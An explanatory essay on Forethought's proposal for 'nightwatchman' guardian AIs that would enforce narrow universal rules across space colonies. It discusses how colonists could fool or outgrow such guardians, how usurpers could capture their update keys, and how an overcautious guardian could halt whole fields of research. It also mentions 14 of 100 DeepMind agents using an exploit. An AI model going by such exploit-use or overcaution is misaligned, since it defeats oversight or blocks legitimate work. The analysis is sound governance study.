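For this reason Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all colonies and the whole future, to be far below one. With 20 billion reachable galaxies of 100 billion stars each, keeping that number to one in a hundred would require each nightwatchman's probability of failure to be at most 5 × 10⁻²⁴. Data storage could meet this standard. On Finnveden's assumptions about memory errors, nine copies of every bit would leave about a one in 1,800 chance of losing any part of a petabyte at any of those stars within a billion years, if the copies failed independently. Nobody can calculate this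 way how likely a nightwatchman is to misjudge a case or be tricked.

Settlers could also use the nightwatchman to make binding contracts. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to run "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible, if Andy in the Andromeda galaxy runs copies of Earl. From a distance, a computer running copies of Earl probably looks the same as one running hedonium. Even if Earl could tell the difference, Andy could cheat for more than 2 million years before Earl found out and stopped running hedonium. A nightwatchman in Andromeda could inspect Andy's computers and enforce the deal. More tentatively, Forethought suggests that nightwatchmen might collect taxes for shared projects such as scientific research or defence against aliens.

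These rules are much narrower than a full set of values. At the icy moon, the nightwatchman would probably let the colony's AI dig up the ocean, because digging breaks none of the universal rules unless the structures can suffer on a vast scale. Fulfilling the designers' wish to spare living things would still depend on the colony's own AI.

### Why it cannot follow later

Slow probes and probes that cannot replicate, such as Voyager 1, need no nightwatchman. Forethought says that the system must be in place before anyone launches a probe that could win a race for space if it started one, or that could cause a galaxy-wide disaster. Nobody yet knows how capable such a probe would have to be, so a cautious rule would take effect early.

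Suppose designers send an unguarded probe to a star 1,000 light-years away and a nightwatchman ten years later at the same speed. If the colony's industry doubles every year, it will have grown a thousandfold by the time the nightwatchman lands. The colony will also have any advantage that defenders enjoy.

A faster nightwatchman might still overtake a probe that had already left. Over 1,000 light years, a nightwatchman travelling at 99 per cent of light speed would arrive about 230 years before a probe that had left ten years earlier at 80 per cent. But it would have to know where the probe was going, and designers would need one for every unguarded probe. A radio message could deliver the nightwatchman's software sooner still, but the probe would have to agree to install it, and the probes that most needed a nightwatchman would be the least likely to agree.

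### A colony votes for a weapon

Suppose that the colony at the icy moon has grown to billions of inhabitants. It votes to build a device that could trigger vacuum decay, hoping to frighten its neighbours into concessions. Forethought describes the nightwatchman's powers only in general terms, but they suggest roughly this sequence:

1. The vote itself breaks no rule, since settlers may govern themselves as they wish. The nightwatchman starts to inspect the relevant factories more closely.
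2. Audits show that the colony is running simulations of the device and making parts for it.
3. The nightwatchman works out whether the machine really is a weapon or only a particle accelerator for research. It may demand access to the site or a safer design.
4. If the colony refuses, the nightwatchman cuts off the power or takes over the site. It also checks departing probes, so that the builders cannot continue elsewhere.
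5. Once the danger is over, it withdraws. Dissolving the parliament or punishing people for their votes would go beyond its task.

None of this requires a message to Earth. Colonists who think the ban is mistaken can ask for a change, but the ban stays in force during the 2,000 years they wait for an answer.

In making the judgement in step 3, an overcautious nightwatchman might stop research in whole fields of physics at every star, while a single mistake by a lenient one could destroy everything.

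The colonists might also become cleverer than the nightwatchman. The nightwatchman could prevent this by forbidding any mind that surpassed its own, but that would limit the intelligence of every colony for as long as it ruled. It could instead improve itself, but it would then have to trust a successor it cannot fully predict. This gives designers another reason to wait for technological maturity before launching, because neither side would then have much left to invent.

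### Permanent rules and constant surveillance

Forethought concedes that its proposal is itself a lock-in event. Rules that are too broad and too hard to change could end moral progress. If they are too narrow or too easy to change, rogue settlers will get around them or rewrite them. Forethought argues that the alternatives lock in more, such as filling the universe with hedonium or letting a very wise AI make all the important decisions at every star. Clark likens the nightwatchman to an eternal government and points out that it would rule out some futures people might want, such as unlimited expansion or a world where superintelligences fight each other.

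A reader who replied to Forethought on the Effective Altruism Forum would rather learn by trial than by reflection alone. Before anyone left the solar system, people's resources would increase tenfold at a time, with a pause after each step to see what went wrong. The reader counts about nine steps until everyone has a full share of the Sun's output. The count would be about thirteen if measured in energy, since the Sun gives off some 20 trillion times as much as humanity uses. These trials would reveal many faults in the rules while people could still fix them, but they could not show how a colony behaves after a million years on its own.

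Surveillance would probably have to be extensive. Forethought thinks a nightwatchman might need to monitor every large industrial facility, but hopes it could leave individuals alone. That would be milder than Bostrom's "freedom tags", devices that would watch every person to prevent catastrophic crimes.

That hope is reasonable for launches and superweapons, if they need heavy industry, but much weaker for suffering. Anyone with a large enough computer could run a billion miserable minds, and from outside it would look the same as a computer running a billion happy ones. Earl has the same problem with Andy. To enforce a ban on suffering, the nightwatchman would have to inspect the minds themselves.

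Forethought says it would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that a nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. It argues that no present government should have such power, because tools for finding terrorists can also find dissidents. It expects engineers will eventually be able to build provably secure AI with a precisely specified task. But a proof can only show that a program meets its specification, so it would not catch a mistaken definition of astronomical suffering.

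Nightwatchmen could end the surveillance by switching themselves off once all the reachable stars have owners and the expansion of the universe has cut the galaxies off from one another. Forethought notes that most lives might come after that point. An even smaller share of lives would be under surveillance if civilisations first stayed dormant for billions of years, as some people have proposed, until a colder universe let them do more computing with the same energy.

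This isolation is about 150 billion years away by Ord's figures, eleven times the present age of the universe. A nightwatchman would have to keep its goals that long and then give up power willingly. Galaxies within one group would also stay in contact, so a later disaster could still destroy a whole group. Forethought admits that if the nightwatchman switched off, nobody would be left to prevent suffering.

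### One design or many

If every star had the same guardian AI, a single bug could endanger every colony at once. Designers could build several very different guardians to enforce the same rules, but each new design increases the chance that at least one is flawed. In the table, each design is assumed to have an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw and to guard an equal share of the colonies.

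| Number of designs | Chance that at least one is flawed | Chance that all are flawed | Expected share of colonies with a flawed nightwatchman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | practically zero | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | practically zero | 1% |

If the flaw makes a nightwatchman oppress its own colony, the expected share of victims is the same however many designs there are, but having many designs makes it almost certain that some colonies stay free. If the flaw instead lets a colony trigger vacuum decay, one bad design is enough to destroy everyone, so a single design is much safer. The better choice therefore depends partly on whether such disasters are physically possible.

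Designers could avoid part of this trade-off by putting three different designs on every probe and letting the majority decide. If their flaws were independent, the chance that at least two of the three were flawed would be 0.03 per cent. But teams that use similar training methods and the same written rules are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

Guardians that share one design need not all fail together. DeepMind's 100 agents all ran the same model, but only 14 used the exploit. However, after one agent had found the flaw, the others could learn of it from their shared library. A colony that discovered how to fool its guardian could likewise broadcast the method. Neighbours 10 light-years away would receive it after 10 years. If Earth were 1,000 light-years away, a remedy from there would take at least 2,000 years, because news of the problem would have to reach Earth first.

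### Changing the rules after launch

Forethought wants nightwatchmen to accept updates from legitimate authorities. For example, somebody who discovers a new way of destroying the universe could warn every nightwatchman, or everyone could vote to add a new prohibition.

The warning could include the physics behind the danger, so that a nightwatchman could check it without having to trust the sender. But this explanation would also teach the method to anyone listening, so the senders would need to encrypt the message. Forethought doubts that such warnings will be necessary, because it expects scientists to identify the main dangers before anyone leaves the solar system.

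A vote is much harder to organise. If one place counts the ballots, the question has to travel out, the ballots have to come back and the result has to travel out again. The three trips take about 225,000 years for voters on the far side of the Milky Way and 7.5 million years for voters in Andromeda. In more than 24 out of 25 reachable galaxies, the expansion of the universe would prevent settlers from completing even one such vote with Earth.

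Nightwatchmen also can't just obey whoever governs Earth, because after a million years that might be a conqueror, a machine or nobody. They would need a rule for recognising authority, such as a majority of all living persons, and a definition of a person that stops anyone from gaining a majority by making copies. Even a sound procedure can serve a narrow group. In the discussion of *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, one commenter warns that rich people can legally get laws passed in their own favour. If they did this with the universal code, the nightwatchmen's orders would be valid even though they served the rich.

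The standard defence against forged orders is a digital signature. The authority keeps a secret key for signing messages, and each probe carries a matching public key, which can check a signature but not produce one. Over a million years, somebody would have plenty of time to steal the secret key or find a way to forge signatures without it, and either would defeat this defence.

Designers could make theft harder by giving ten keys to holders at ten different stars and requiring several signatures on every order. Suppose that over some long period each holder, independently of the others, has a 10 per cent chance of falling under a usurper's control and a separate 10 per cent chance of losing its key. The last two columns show each danger separately.

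| Signatures required | Chance that a usurper can change the rules | Chance that too few keys survive to change them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 1 in 14 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 7 of 10 | 1 in 110,000 | 1 in 78 |
| 10 of 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 2 in 3 |

Making the code easier to revise also makes it easier to capture, and the compromise of requiring seven signatures works only while the risks of any one key being captured or lost stay low. If both risks rose to 50 per cent, there would be a one in six chance of a usurper controlling enough keys and a five in six chance of too many being lost. The holders would have to replace their keys regularly and choose successors they could trust, so the security of the code would again depend on institutions.

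A signature also proves only who sent an order, not whether the sender should still be obeyed. Designers could limit what any update may do, such as by forbidding updates that extend the nightwatchman's powers beyond the three original harms, or by delaying each update several thousand years so that those at other stars have time to object. These limits would slow down reformers as well as usurpers.

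### A fixed code, an updatable code or none

Without a guardian AI, each colony would be free to correct its own mistakes, but nobody could stop it from harming the others. If the designers include one, they must decide how far to trust their first version of the rules.

| | Fixed code | Updatable code | No nightwatchman |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mistake in the rules | Permanent at every star | Correctable wherever messages still arrive | Each colony makes and corrects its own |
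| Main route to abuse | A flaw in the nightwatchman | The same, plus a forged or captured update | A colony's own rulers, or a conqueror |
| A colony that builds a forbidden weapon | The nightwatchman stops it | The nightwatchman stops it, unless an update has lifted the ban | Other colonies must rely on their defences |
| Galaxies beyond the reach of messages | Keep the original rules | Keep the last version they received | Set their own rules |

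Designers could also give the nightwatchmen an expiry date. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary, to keep options open. This works well on Earth, where people can negotiate a new agreement when the old one runs out, but distant colonies could not do so in any reasonable time. If their nightwatchmen shut down after a million years, a bad code would end, but a colony that wanted a forbidden weapon could wait until then and build it.

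Some rules can be made harder to change than others. Whether a certain experiment would trigger vacuum decay is a question of physics, and the answer does not depend on people's values. Once scientists are sure that it would, designers lose little by making a ban on the experiment permanent. People may still have a great deal to learn about what counts as suffering and how much of it a colony should be allowed to cause. The case for an update channel is therefore much stronger for rules about suffering, despite the risk of capture. If a usurper gained control of the channel, the permanent ban would still protect every other star from vacuum decay, but the usurper could legalise cruelty wherever the signal reached.
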